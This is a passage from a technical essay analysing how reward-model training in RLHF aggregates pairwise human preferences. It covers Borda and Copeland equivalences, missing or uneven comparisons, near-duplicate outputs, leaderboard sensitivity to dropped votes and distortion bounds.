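The alternative is to let raters differ and predict what each would have said. A mixture model treats raters as belonging to several types, each with its own reference ranking. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which type each rater probably belongs to and revising the types to suit their likely members. The fitted model then gives probabilities for the comparisons a rater never made. Lu developed a method for fitting Mallows mixtures to arbitrary sets of pairwise comparisons, and used it to fit six types to sushi rankings and five to film ratings. Lu reports that the learned mixtures were accurate, and also tested how well they predicted missing sushi preferences.

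Those datasets have many judgments per person, but one comparison per rater gives little evidence of which raters are alike. Zhao and Xia warn in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that partial orders may not identify a mixture's parameters, so different mixtures can produce the same data. The evenly split populations in the previous section are an example. A predictor that can't separate types must use the pooled win rate for each pair. Here that means predicting that all 102 raters hold the ranking A, B, C, D, which gives A a Borda score of 306 and B a score of 204.

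### How do the answers compare?

The table applies the methods to the 102 raters, and then to 1,020 raters who report in the same proportions.

| Method | Assumption | 102 raters | 1,020 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Any completion may be true | A, at most 2 points per rater behind | A, still at most 2 points per rater behind |
| Winning probability | All completions are equally likely | A wins in about 96% | A wins in nearly 100% |
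| Expected score with a Mallows prior | Rankings cluster around B, A, C, D, with φ = 0.5 | B leads by about 13 points | B leads by about 129 points |
| Maximum likelihood | One true order, with 60% of reports agreeing on average | A first, by odds of 985 to 1 over B, A, C, D | A first, by odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 |

Adding raters makes the probabilistic answers more confident, including the wrong prior's preference for B, but leaves the worst case unchanged. A winning probability near 100% therefore depends on both the reports and the assumed prior, and the reports alone may still leave the winner undecided.

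The difference matters most when the missing judgments differ systematically from the recorded ones. Suppose 60% of people prefer D to A but only a tenth of them record a judgment, while half of those who prefer A do. A then wins 77% of the recorded comparisons, although only 40% of people prefer it. Collecting ten times as many comparisons in the same way makes the estimate more precise, but it stays around 77%. Maximum likelihood and pooled predictions carry this error into the result. Uniform completion pulls the estimate towards one half, but doesn't show whether the true figure is above or below one half.

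In the 102-rater example, A loses its majority over D if fewer than 34 of the 85 raters who didn't compare the two prefer A. Self-selection could make this plausible. The minimax bound still holds in that case, as long as the recorded reports are truthful and the 102 raters are the people whose preferences matter.

### Could these methods supply training labels?

Reward-model training can use a soft label, a probability q that a rater prefers y to y′, in place of a definite choice. Writing d for the difference between their scores, the loss for the pair becomes

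− q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

and is smallest when σ(d) = q. A developer can also multiply a comparison's loss by a confidence weight, so that doubtful comparisons count for less.

Winning probability is the wrong quantity for a soft label because it depends on how many raters there are. A label of 0.96 corresponds to a score gap of about 3.2. Doubling the number of raters without changing any proportion raises A's winning probability to about 99.5% and the gap to 5.2. The increase reflects only how much data the developer collected, but fine-tuning would treat it as a stronger preference. Winning probability makes more sense as a weight on the whole prompt, though it still depends on the distribution over completions.

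Minimax regret does not use probabilities. Dividing A's maximum regret of 204 by the largest possible value, 306, and subtracting the result from 1 would give a weight of one third, but the theory provides no reason to prefer this conversion to another.

A soft label requires a quantity like the predicted share of raters who prefer one output to another. Uniform completion would set this share at 69% for A over D and 58% for A over B, while pooled prediction would set both at 100%. The reports behind the two pairs are equally strong, so the gap between 69% and 58% comes from how uniform completion treats the other comparisons. Predictions fitted to the same comparisons contain no new human judgments, so counting each predicted label as a separate observation in training would overstate how much the developer knows.

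The evaluations described here tested these methods on elections and rankings, so they don't establish whether such labels would improve a trained model. A developer could check this directly with a dataset such as MultiPref, which has four raters per pair. They could hide some of the judgments, predict them, and compare reward models trained on the predictions with models trained on the real labels. Even a good result would apply only to the kinds of judgment that raters had recorded, because hiding judgments at random can't reproduce the reasons others are missing.

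## Which voting rule does reward-model training apply to pooled comparisons?

The standard pipeline pools all raters' comparisons and fits one reward model to them, without using any of these methods. The fitting procedure therefore determines how disagreements between raters are settled. In the idealised case mentioned earlier, it ranks the outputs as the Borda rule would. If developers first replace the multiple labels on each pair with the majority label, the same procedure ranks the outputs as the Copeland rule would.

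### The Borda theorem

Take one prompt and m outputs. Suppose the developer knows, for every pair, the share of the population that prefers y to z, written P(y over z). Suppose also that every pair counts equally in the loss, and that the reward model has a free score for each output, so it can change one score without changing any other. Training then minimises

L(r) = − Σ P(y over z) · log σ( r(y) − r(z) )

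where the sum runs over all ordered pairs, so the people on each side of a disagreement contribute a term. The theorem states that if finite scores minimise this loss, they put the outputs in the order of their Borda scores. Here Borda(y) is the sum of y's win rates against the other outputs.

The proof, which Halpern and colleagues give in a slightly more general form, takes two steps. Raising r(y) a little changes the loss at the rate

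Σ [ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − P(y over z) ], summed over the other outputs z

At the minimum this rate is zero for every y, so

Borda(y) = Σ σ( r(y) − r(z) )

The right-hand side is the total of the model's predicted win rates for y. The fitted model therefore gets each output's total right, though it may be wrong about every individual pair.

Now add ½ to both sides, as if each output had also tied with itself. The right-hand side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all m outputs. This function is the same for every output and always increases with t, so a higher Borda score means a higher reward, and equal Borda scores mean equal rewards.

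The first step is much older than RLHF. Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* states the condition for sports teams, which is that each team's expected wins must equal its actual wins. Halpern and colleagues trace the same condition through work by Ford in 1957, Daniels in 1969 and Jech in 1983. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the win rates, in which case ranking by Borda recovers the true scores. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in close to its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). The theorem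 matters most when no set of scores can reproduce the raters' disagreement.

When every pair has equal weight, the fit depends only on each output's total wins. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each. Reversing all three results still leaves each output with one win, so the scores don't change. The fit doesn't use information about which outputs beat which, and that information determines whether there is a Condorcet winner.

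### A case where Borda and the majority disagree

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give a small example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). Five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is a majority's first choice and beats each rival by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. But red wins the Borda count with 7 points, while blue has 6 and green has 2.

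Solving the equations above gives scores of 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The table compares the real shares with the shares these scores predict.

| Pair | Real share | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Red's two rates add up to 140% in both columns, as the proof requires. To match that total, the model has to understate red's unanimous win over green and overstate red's support against blue. It therefore predicts that most people prefer red to blue, although most prefer blue.

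Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this result as counterintuitive, but one argument for red is that nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable outputs over those with a narrower majority behind them, and they note the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. The better choice may depend on how strongly the two people object to blue, which comparisons don't record.

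### What changes when developers merge labels?

The proof doesn't require P(y over z) to be the share of people who prefer y to z. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. A developer can replace P(y over z) and P(z over y) with any two numbers, as long as they add up to the same total for every pair. The fit then ranks each output by the sum of its numbers.

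Suppose several raters judge each pair of outputs and the developer keeps only the majority's verdict. The winner of a pair gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so an output's sum is the number of majority contests it wins, which is its Copeland score. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers of many prominent deployments merge labels this way and treat the discarded disagreement as noise.

In the colour example, merging the labels ranks blue first with two wins, red second with one, and green last with none. In the opening example with 23 raters, the three outputs tie under Copeland, so training on merged labels gives them all the same score. Training on unmerged labels ranks them C, B, A.

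Merging each pair's votes into one majority label makes training rank a Condorcet winner first, but it discards the size of each majority. A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote both become a 1. If a prompt has only two outputs, as in HelpSteer2, merging can't change their order, but it does change the gap between their rewards. With a 60% majority, training on unmerged votes settles on a gap of 0.41. With a merged label, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimizes it.

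The same problem affects the proof. Hamilton and colleagues give Ford's condition for finite scores to exist, which is that however one divides the outputs into two groups, some output in the second group must have beaten some output in the first. An output that wins every contest violates this condition. It would need a predicted win rate of 100% against every rival, but σ never reaches 1. Under merged labels, every Condorcet winner wins every contest. Xiao and colleagues set the derivatives to zero, so their proof assumes finite scores even when there is a Condorcet winner, which is the case where the result is most useful.

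A small penalty on large scores repairs it. Adding (λ/2) · Σ r(y)² to the loss changes the condition at the minimum to

Copeland(y) + ½ = f( r(y) ) + λ · r(y)

The right-hand side still increases with the score, so the order still follows Copeland. But the size of the gaps now depends on λ. In the colour example, blue's lead over red is 1.76 when λ = 0.1 and 3.39 when λ = 0.01. These leads would be the same if all five people had preferred blue to red.

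Both results also assume that each output's score can be set independently, which isn't true of a real reward model. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are linear in fixed features of the output. They prove that ordinary training can then miss a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when each pair has the same number of comparisons. Fitting to each pair's majority verdict avoids this failure, but neither method guarantees that an output everyone prefers to another will score higher.

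### Does having one label per pair make training respect majorities?

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well if it applies the Borda rule and can pass over a Condorcet winner. They answer that developers usually pay for only one rater per comparison, because a second would double the cost. The recorded share for each pair is then either 0 or 1, so merging labels has no effect, and Borda and Copeland give the same order.

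The theorem assumes the following about the labels on a prompt:

- For every two distinct outputs, exactly one rater supplies a comparison. The paper's introduction says "at most one", but the formal assumption leaves no pair out. Nine outputs therefore need 36 labels.
- Different raters may judge different pairs.
- The labels may form a cycle, even if they all come from one rater.

The proof also assumes that every pair has equal weight and that each output's score can be set independently. Under these conditions, training is Condorcet consistent, meaning it puts a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. It also satisfies pairwise majority consistency, meaning that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, training returns that ranking. When each pair has only one label, the majority preference is just the preference of the one annotator who judged that pair.

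Xiao and colleagues offer this as a theoretical explanation for RLHF's strong performance. They also call the property "largely incidental" because it results from limited budgets, and they recommend merging labels if developers start collecting several per pair.

The mathematics is sound once the penalty is added, but the explanation is weak. In InstructGPT, Arena and PRISM, the labels on a prompt usually come from one person. If that person ranked all the outputs, every reasonable voting rule, including Borda, returns their ranking. Xiao and colleagues cite InstructGPT's four to nine outputs per prompt as a setting where cycles could arise, but the contractors ranked those outputs, and a ranking has no cycles. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several raters per pair, and each best-of-four choice in Community Alignment leaves three pairs unlabelled. The theorem adds something only when different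 people judge the pairs among three or more outputs and no pair is missing, which is not the case in any of these six datasets.

Even where the assumption holds, the winner that training recovers is the winner of the recorded labels. The population may prefer something else. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to each of three rivals, and a different person, chosen at random, labels each pair. A is the population's Condorcet winner, but all three of its labels favour it with a probability of only 0.6³, or 0.216. If people are evenly split on the other pairs, the chances are:

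| Condorcet winner in the recorded labels | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 21.6% |
| One of the three rivals | 30.0% |
| None | 48.4% |

Training is then more likely to pick a false Condorcet winner than the true one. More labels on each pair would identify A more reliably, but they would also violate the assumption that each pair has only one label. Unless the developer merged each pair's labels into one, training would apply the Borda rule again.

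The guarantee doesn't apply when the labels have no Condorcet winner, which becomes common as the number of outputs grows. If every label were a coin toss, the labels would have a Condorcet winner for 75% of prompts with three outputs, 50% with four and 3.5% with nine. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that majority cycles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows. Xiao and colleagues describe the same result as applying when the number of outputs grows, with as few as three raters. The number of outputs must be what matters, because with three outputs and completely random rankings, the chance of a cycle stays below 9% however many raters there are.

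Another difficulty is that the theorem treats each prompt separately, while a reward model learns from all of them together. Suppose a thousand prompts each have a red-like, a blue-like and a green-like answer, and people's tastes match the colour example. Each pair on each prompt gets one label from a random person. Across the dataset, about 60% of the labels on red–blue pairs favour blue, and the labels on the other pairs also come close to their real shares. A network that gives each kind of answer the same score on every prompt therefore minimises almost the same loss as before, and puts red first.

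To follow Copeland on each prompt, the network would have to memorise that prompt's three labels, which is the sort of overfitting OpenAI changed its training procedure to avoid. Even then, blue would be the recorded Condorcet winner on only 36% of prompts, compared with 40% for red, with a cycle on the rest. A reward model that generalises well treats each label as a sample of the population's opinions, so it ends up closer to the population's Borda ranking.

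### How fine-tuning magnifies small differences

Ideal fine-tuning multiplies each output's old probability by a factor proportional to exp( r(y)/β ). The outputs with the highest Borda scores therefore gain the most, as Halpern and colleagues point out, but how much they gain depends heavily on β.

With two outputs, the fitted gap is log( P/(1 − P) ), so fine-tuning multiplies the odds between them by

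( P/(1 − P) )^(1/β)

A 60% majority corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. When β = 0.1, this factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that used to produce the two outputs equally often now produces the majority's choice 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues call this concentration on a few high-scoring outputs "preference collapse". It amplifies majority views and reduces variety.

When the scores favour the wrong output, fine-tuning also amplifies the error. In the colour example with β = 0.1, a model that began with equal probabilities would answer red about 95% of the time and blue about 5%, although blue is the first choice of 60% of people.

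Xiao and colleagues propose a different target, group preference matching. To compute it, they divide the raters into groups whose preferences a Bradley–Terry model can represent, find the matching distribution for each group, and average those distributions, weighted by group size. In practice they approximate the target by each output's share of first places, which would give 60% blue and 40% red. But pairwise comparisons don't determine first-place shares, as the earlier example of evenly split populations showed. That example also contradicts the paper's claim that the target is the same however one divides the raters. If half the raters report the ranking A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every win rate is 50%. Treating them as one group therefore gives each output a third, while treating them as two groups gives A and C half each and B nothing.

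A single rater can erase a small lead, even one that fine-tuning would greatly amplify. In the 23-rater example, C wins 25 of its 46 comparisons and B wins 24, which gives C a lead of 0.058. Fine-tuning multiplies the odds of C over B by 1.8 when β = 0.1 and by about 340 when β = 0.01. If one of the four raters who reported A, B, C had put B above A, then B and C would have tied, and fine-tuning would have left the odds between them unchanged, even though no one's view of C had changed.

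Xiao and colleagues observe that a small enough β makes the highest-scoring output the most probable one, whatever the old model preferred. If the old model was twice as likely to produce B as C, C becomes more likely than B only when β is below about 0.084. At a β of 0.01, that one extra win makes C about 170 times as likely as B.

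## How far does the result depend on which comparisons are missing?

The Borda theorem assumes that every pair of outputs counts equally in the loss. Real datasets leave some pairs out and cover others unevenly, and this can change which output ranks first even with unlimited raters.

Suppose a third of raters hold each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If all three pairs have the same number of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model gives the outputs equal scores. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the winner changes when the data omit one pair. With only two pairs left, the scores can match both shares exactly. A share of two thirds means odds of 2 to 1, so neighbouring outputs in the resulting ranking are ln 2, or about 0.69,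 apart.

| Pair left out | Fitted order | Predicted share preferring first to last | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | 80% | 33% |
| A and B | B, C, A | 80% | 33% |
| B and C | C, A, B | 80% | 33% |

In every row, two thirds of raters prefer the last output to the first. But with β = 0.1, ideal fine-tuning would multiply the odds of the model producing the first output rather than the last by about a million.

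Comparing A and C less often than the other pairs is enough to affect the result. If raters compare them half as often, A leads B by 0.17 and C by 0.34. Fine-tuning with β = 0.1 then multiplies the odds of A over C by about 29.

The effect doesn't require a cycle either. In the earlier colour example, blue was the Condorcet winner, but red scored highest when every pair counted equally. If nobody compares red with green, red's unanimous win over green doesn't count, and the result moves towards the majority's choice, with blue leading both rivals by 0.41.

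### How the loss weights each pair

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain this by rewriting the Bradley–Terry loss. Apart from a constant factor, the expected loss on one prompt is

constant + Σ w(y, z) · KL( P(y over z) ‖ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) )

The sum runs over pairs, and w(y, z) is the proportion of all comparisons that are between y and z. The KL term measures the mismatch between the real and predicted shares, and is zero when they agree.

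If some set of scores matches every share exactly, those scores minimise the loss whatever the weights are. More data will then remove any error from uneven sampling, provided the compared pairs link all the outputs. If no scores match every share, as in the cycle, the weights determine which shares the fitted scores match less closely.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this on synthetic data. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted shares was 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed a Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 when they did not. The scores approached the best available fit in both cases, but in the second, even that fit predicts many of the shares incorrectly.

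### When raters' choices determine the missing pairs

When raters pick only the best of several outputs, the data contains no comparisons between the outputs they didn't pick. Which comparisons are missing therefore depends on what the raters prefer.

Suppose many raters see the same outputs and a share p(y) of them choose y. Each of those raters supplies one win for y over every other output, so the odds in favour of y in the recorded comparisons between y and z are p(y) to p(z). Scores of r(y) = ln p(y) match all these odds exactly. Training therefore ranks the outputs by first-place votes, which is the plurality rule, instead of the Borda rule it would follow if the data included comparisons among the outputs each rater didn't choose.

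In the opening example with 23 raters, training on complete rankings orders the outputs C, B, A. If the same raters report only their favourites, the scores are ln 9 for B, ln 8 for A and ln 6 for C. C falls from first to last although the raters' preferences are unchanged. A developer who converted each best-of-four choice in Community Alignment into three pairs would, in the idealised case, have the same problem. InstructGPT's contractors avoided it by ranking all the outputs they saw.

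### Margin and connectivity

When comparisons are limited, the choice of pairs also affects how noisy the fitted scores are. Pukdee and colleagues measure accuracy as the chance that the fitted scores put two randomly drawn outputs in the same order as the true scores. They prove a bound that depends on two quantities.

The margin of a pair is the absolute difference between its true scores. Connectivity, λ, measures how well the compared pairs tie down the scores of the outputs that matter. For any two candidate score functions f and g, take the ratio

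average of [ ( f(y) − f(z) ) − ( g(y) − g(z) ) ]² over the compared pairs ÷ variance of f − g over the outputs that matter

and let λ be its lowest value. When λ is close to zero, two score functions can agree on almost everything the raters compared and still disagree widely elsewhere. If the true score function is among the candidates, then with high probability, for every k > 0,

accuracy ≥ P( margin ≥ k ) − D · C / ( k² λ )

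where D is a constant and C falls as comparisons accumulate and rises with the flexibility of the model.

If each output's score can vary independently, λ depends only on the comparison graph, whose nodes are outputs and whose edges join compared pairs. λ is then equivalent to the graph's Fiedler value, a standard measure of how hard it is to cut a graph in two. The table gives λ for several designs, assuming that each design divides the same total number of comparisons evenly among its listed pairs and that all outputs matter equally.

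| Pairs that raters compare | λ with 4 outputs | λ with 9 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 2.67 | 2.25 |
| One output against each of the others | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| Neighbours around a ring | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| Neighbours along a chain | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Pairs within two separate groups | 0 | 0 |

With nine outputs, the error term in the bound is about 17 times larger for a chain than for a design that covers every pair. Arena matches models of similar strength, which probably makes its graph more like a chain. The bound is useful for comparing designs like these, but its constants are too loose for calculating how many labels a developer needs.

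In simulations, a small neural network learned from comparisons generated by a known score function. Spacing the true scores evenly, which enlarges the smallest margins, raised accuracy most when comparisons were scarce. Accuracy was poor when connectivity was low, but it wasn't always good when connectivity was high. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

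The team also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets, each model a linear layer on top of fixed features from Llama 3.1, an open language model. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, and another reward model labeled them.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
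| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Despite its smaller margins, SHP had higher accuracy than the two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's higher connectivity. Four datasets are weak evidence for this explanation, since they also differ in their prompts, outputs and raters. PKU-SafeRLHF also has slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF, despite having about a quarter of its connectivity.

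### When do finite scores exist?

Scores can be infinite even when the graph is connected. Ford's condition for finite scores, discussed earlier, also depends on which output won each comparison. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains that the condition holds when every output can be reached from every other by following arrows drawn from winners to losers.

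The condition can fail in two ways. If no comparison links two groups of outputs, the data don't determine the gap between them. If comparisons link the groups but one group won all of them, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap widens.

The running example with 102 raters fails in the second way, because no arrow leads back up the order from D to A. Maximum likelihood would place all four outputs infinitely far apart.

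The earlier penalty on large scores, (λ/2) · Σ r(y)², keeps them finite (this λ is the penalty's strength, not connectivity). If the loss averages the labels within each pair, the gaps are:

| Penalty strength λ | A's lead over B | A's lead over D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 9.1 |

As in the colour example, the penalty sets the size of the gaps but not the order. With β = 0.1, fine-tuning would multiply the odds of A over B by about 7 million in the first row and 30 trillion in the second. If the loss adds up the comparisons instead of averaging them, having ten times as many raters who answer in the same proportions has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. When the graph is disconnected, the penalty gives each group an average score of zero, which amounts to assuming that the groups are equally good.

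Most preference datasets fail Ford's condition on each prompt, because a ranking by one contractor, or a single comparison of two outputs, always leaves one output undefeated. The score gaps on those prompts must come from regularisation, the point at which training stops, and what the network learns on other prompts.

### Near-duplicate outputs

The result depends on which outputs are included as well as which pairs are compared. Language models often produce several paraphrases of one answer, and each paraphrase adds another output for the rest to be compared with. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that adding paraphrases can change which output standard training ranks first.

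One example has three types of rater and three outputs. The win rates are 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C, and 55% for C over A. An exact copy of C, called C′, is then added to the set.

| Output | Sum of win rates without C′ | Sum of win rates with C′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| C | 0.91 | 1.41 |

C′ adds 0.64 to B's total but only 0.45 to A's, so B overtakes A although the copy reveals nothing new about anyone's preferences.

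A developer can merge exact copies before training. For near copies, Procaccia and colleagues represent each output as a point in space and give it a weight w(y), the share of the space that lies closer to y than to any other sampled output. Training then minimises

− Σ w(y) · w(z) · P(y over z) · log σ( r(y) − r(z) ) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) · r(y)²

The resulting scores rank the outputs by their win rates, weighted by w. If A, B and C start with equal weights, C and its copy C′ share C's third of the weight, and A returns to first place. The team proves that when each rater's preferences vary smoothly across the space, adding a sufficiently close copy barely changes any score.

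One experiment tested the method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. A neural reward model with the standard loss scored romance highest on the original data but art highest once the data included near copies. With the weighted loss, the average reward for each topic stayed about the same.

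This was a constructed example with simulated raters, so it doesn't show how often duplicates cause problems in practice. The theory assumes enough comparisons for every pair, but each answer in the test appeared in only one comparison. Halpern and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on how the developer represents outputs and measures the distance between them. It would be a mistake to treat two answers as near copies if they use similar words but differ in the one fact that matters to raters.

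### How does a reward model fill in unseen pairs?

When scores are free, the gap between two outputs that nobody compared comes from chains of other comparisons. These chains can contradict a unanimous preference. Consider ten raters:

| Number of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | C A B D |
| 3 | A D B C |
| 1 | A B D C |
| 1 | D C A B |

Suppose ten raters all prefer A to B, but the dataset leaves out that pair and covers only three others, each judged by every rater. Four raters prefer A to C, five prefer C to D, and six prefer B to D. The fitted scores match these shares exactly, putting A 0.41 below C, C level with D, and B 0.41 above D. B therefore leads A by 0.81, and the model predicts that 69% of raters prefer B to A. Ford's condition holds here, and more raters with the same preferences would not change the result.

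If every pair counted equally, free scores would never rank an output below one that everyone considers worse, because the output everyone prefers also has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model doesn't have free scores, because it applies the same parameters to every prompt and output. In a linear model, an output's score is a weighted sum of its features. If two new outputs differ in the same features, by the same amounts, as two outputs that raters compared, the model gives both pairs the same difference in score. Raters then don't have to link every output through comparisons, as long as the pairs they judge cover all the ways the features vary.

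Ge and colleagues prove that sharing parameters in this way can reverse a unanimous preference even when every rater ranks every output. Their proof uses three outputs and a near copy of each. In one version, 60% of raters score outputs with feature weights of 1 and 4, and the other 40% use weights of −1 and 0. Bradley–Terry training on their complete rankings gives weights of about 0.22 and 0.09.

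| Output | Features | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
| A′ | 1.9, 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| B′ | 0.9, 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C, but the fitted model puts C first. The 60% like C′ because it has more of the second feature, and the 40% like it because it has less of the first. The remaining pairs largely determine the fitted weights, which favour the first feature too strongly for C′ to rank above C. C and C′ have nearly the same features, so getting their order wrong adds little to the loss. Many more comparisons of C′ with C would eventually correct the order, because they would give that pair more weight in the loss.

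The theorem covers a broad class of convex losses, and Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended it to richer reward models. The theorem shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. Ge and colleagues propose an alternative rule that follows Copeland as closely as the features allow while respecting every unanimous preference. To use this rule, a developer would have to know which preferences are unanimous, which a few comparisons per pair can't establish.

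### What happens when comparisons are removed?

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, tested how few votes it takes to change a leaderboard fitted with the Bradley–Terry model. Trying every small set of votes would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Take two models on either side of a rank boundary, such as first and second place, and estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them.
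3. Remove the votes that contribute most to the gap, refit the scores and check whether the order has changed.

The final refit is exact, so every reported change is real. The search can still miss influential sets of votes, so a ranking that passes may be less stable than it looks.

The table gives the number of removals that were enough to change first place. Huang and colleagues included two sports datasets for comparison.

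| Data | Judge | Votes or games | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, general chat | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Arena, general chat | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
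| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

On Arena's general chat data, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both previews of GPT-4. In each of those votes, one of the two models lost to a far weaker one. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five, and removing just one was enough to change the top ten or the top twenty.

Random deletion had much less effect. When the team removed a random 1% of these votes (about 575), the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100. The leaderboard also has a version that ranks models by confidence intervals and allows ties. In that version, removing 29 votes changed which models ranked first.

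Close scores explain much of this sensitivity. After Huang and colleagues deleted every vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 removals, and deleting the next three models' votes as well raised this to 63. They suggest that MT-bench is more stable because expert raters judged carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also has only six models, and a larger gap in scores at the top would also make it more stable. The basketball data support the explanation based on score gaps, since the ranking of NBA teams was among the easiest to change even though game results contain no rater error.

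A swap between nearly equal scores matters on a leaderboard, where people look at rank, but it matters less for fine-tuning, which depends on the size of the gap. When β = 0.1, a gap of 0.001 between the top two outputs' scores changes the odds between them by only 1%, whichever is ahead.

These experiments also gave each model one free score, while a reward model shares its parameters across thousands of prompts. In a reward model, a single vote could therefore affect many outputs, or have almost no effect because similar votes outweigh it. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models, but they varied the whole dataset. A more direct test would be to remove selected comparisons, retrain the reward model and check which outputs change rank.

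Deletion tests can't show what the missing raters think. Huang and colleagues note that ordinary confidence intervals assume independent draws from the target population, which is doubtful when people choose their own prompts and some vote repeatedly. Their method doesn't need that assumption, but it measures only how much the result depends on the recorded votes. In the earlier example of self-selection, A won 77% of the recorded comparisons although most people preferred D. Reversing that result would require removing more than half the votes, so A would easily pass any deletion test.

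## What can one comparison per rater reveal about raters who disagree?

Suppose a developer has unlimited, randomly chosen raters who together compare every pair of outputs equally often, but each rater makes only one comparison. If raters disagree, the pooled comparisons may still not show which output is best for people on average.

To see why, give each rater a utility between 0 and 1 for each output, and let each rater choose according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

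P(a rater prefers X to Y) = σ( η · ( u(X) − u(Y) ) )

The number η, called the temperature, sets how reliably people choose the output they value more. (Despite the name, a higher η makes choices less random.) Take η = 4 and two groups of raters:

- 30% value X at 1 and Y at 0. They choose X 98.2% of the time.
- 70% value X at 0 and Y at 0.25. They choose X 26.9% of the time.

X wins 0.3 × 98.2% + 0.7 × 26.9%, or about 48.3% of comparisons, so Y wins the majority. But X's average utility is 0.3, which is 0.125 higher than Y's 0.175.

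In another population, everyone values Y above X by 0.017. X again wins 48.3% of comparisons, but here Y is better. More raters would make the 48.3% estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't distinguish the two populations.

This happens because σ flattens as the utility gap grows. The first group's gap is four times as large as the second group's, but it moves the choice probability only about twice as far from one half, so strong preferences count for too little. Halpern and colleagues note that the same problem arises for any non-linear link between utility gaps and choice probabilities, even with only two outputs. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences, so direct preference optimization doesn't avoid the problem.

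Two outputs that each win half their comparisons can differ in average utility by at most about 0.17 when η = 4. This maximum approaches 0.5 as η grows.

### How much can any method lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss by distortion. For a given population, they divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility of what the method selects as the number of raters grows without limit. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1. In the opening example, choosing Y gives a ratio of 0.3/0.175, or about 1.71.

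With one comparison per rater and many outputs, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

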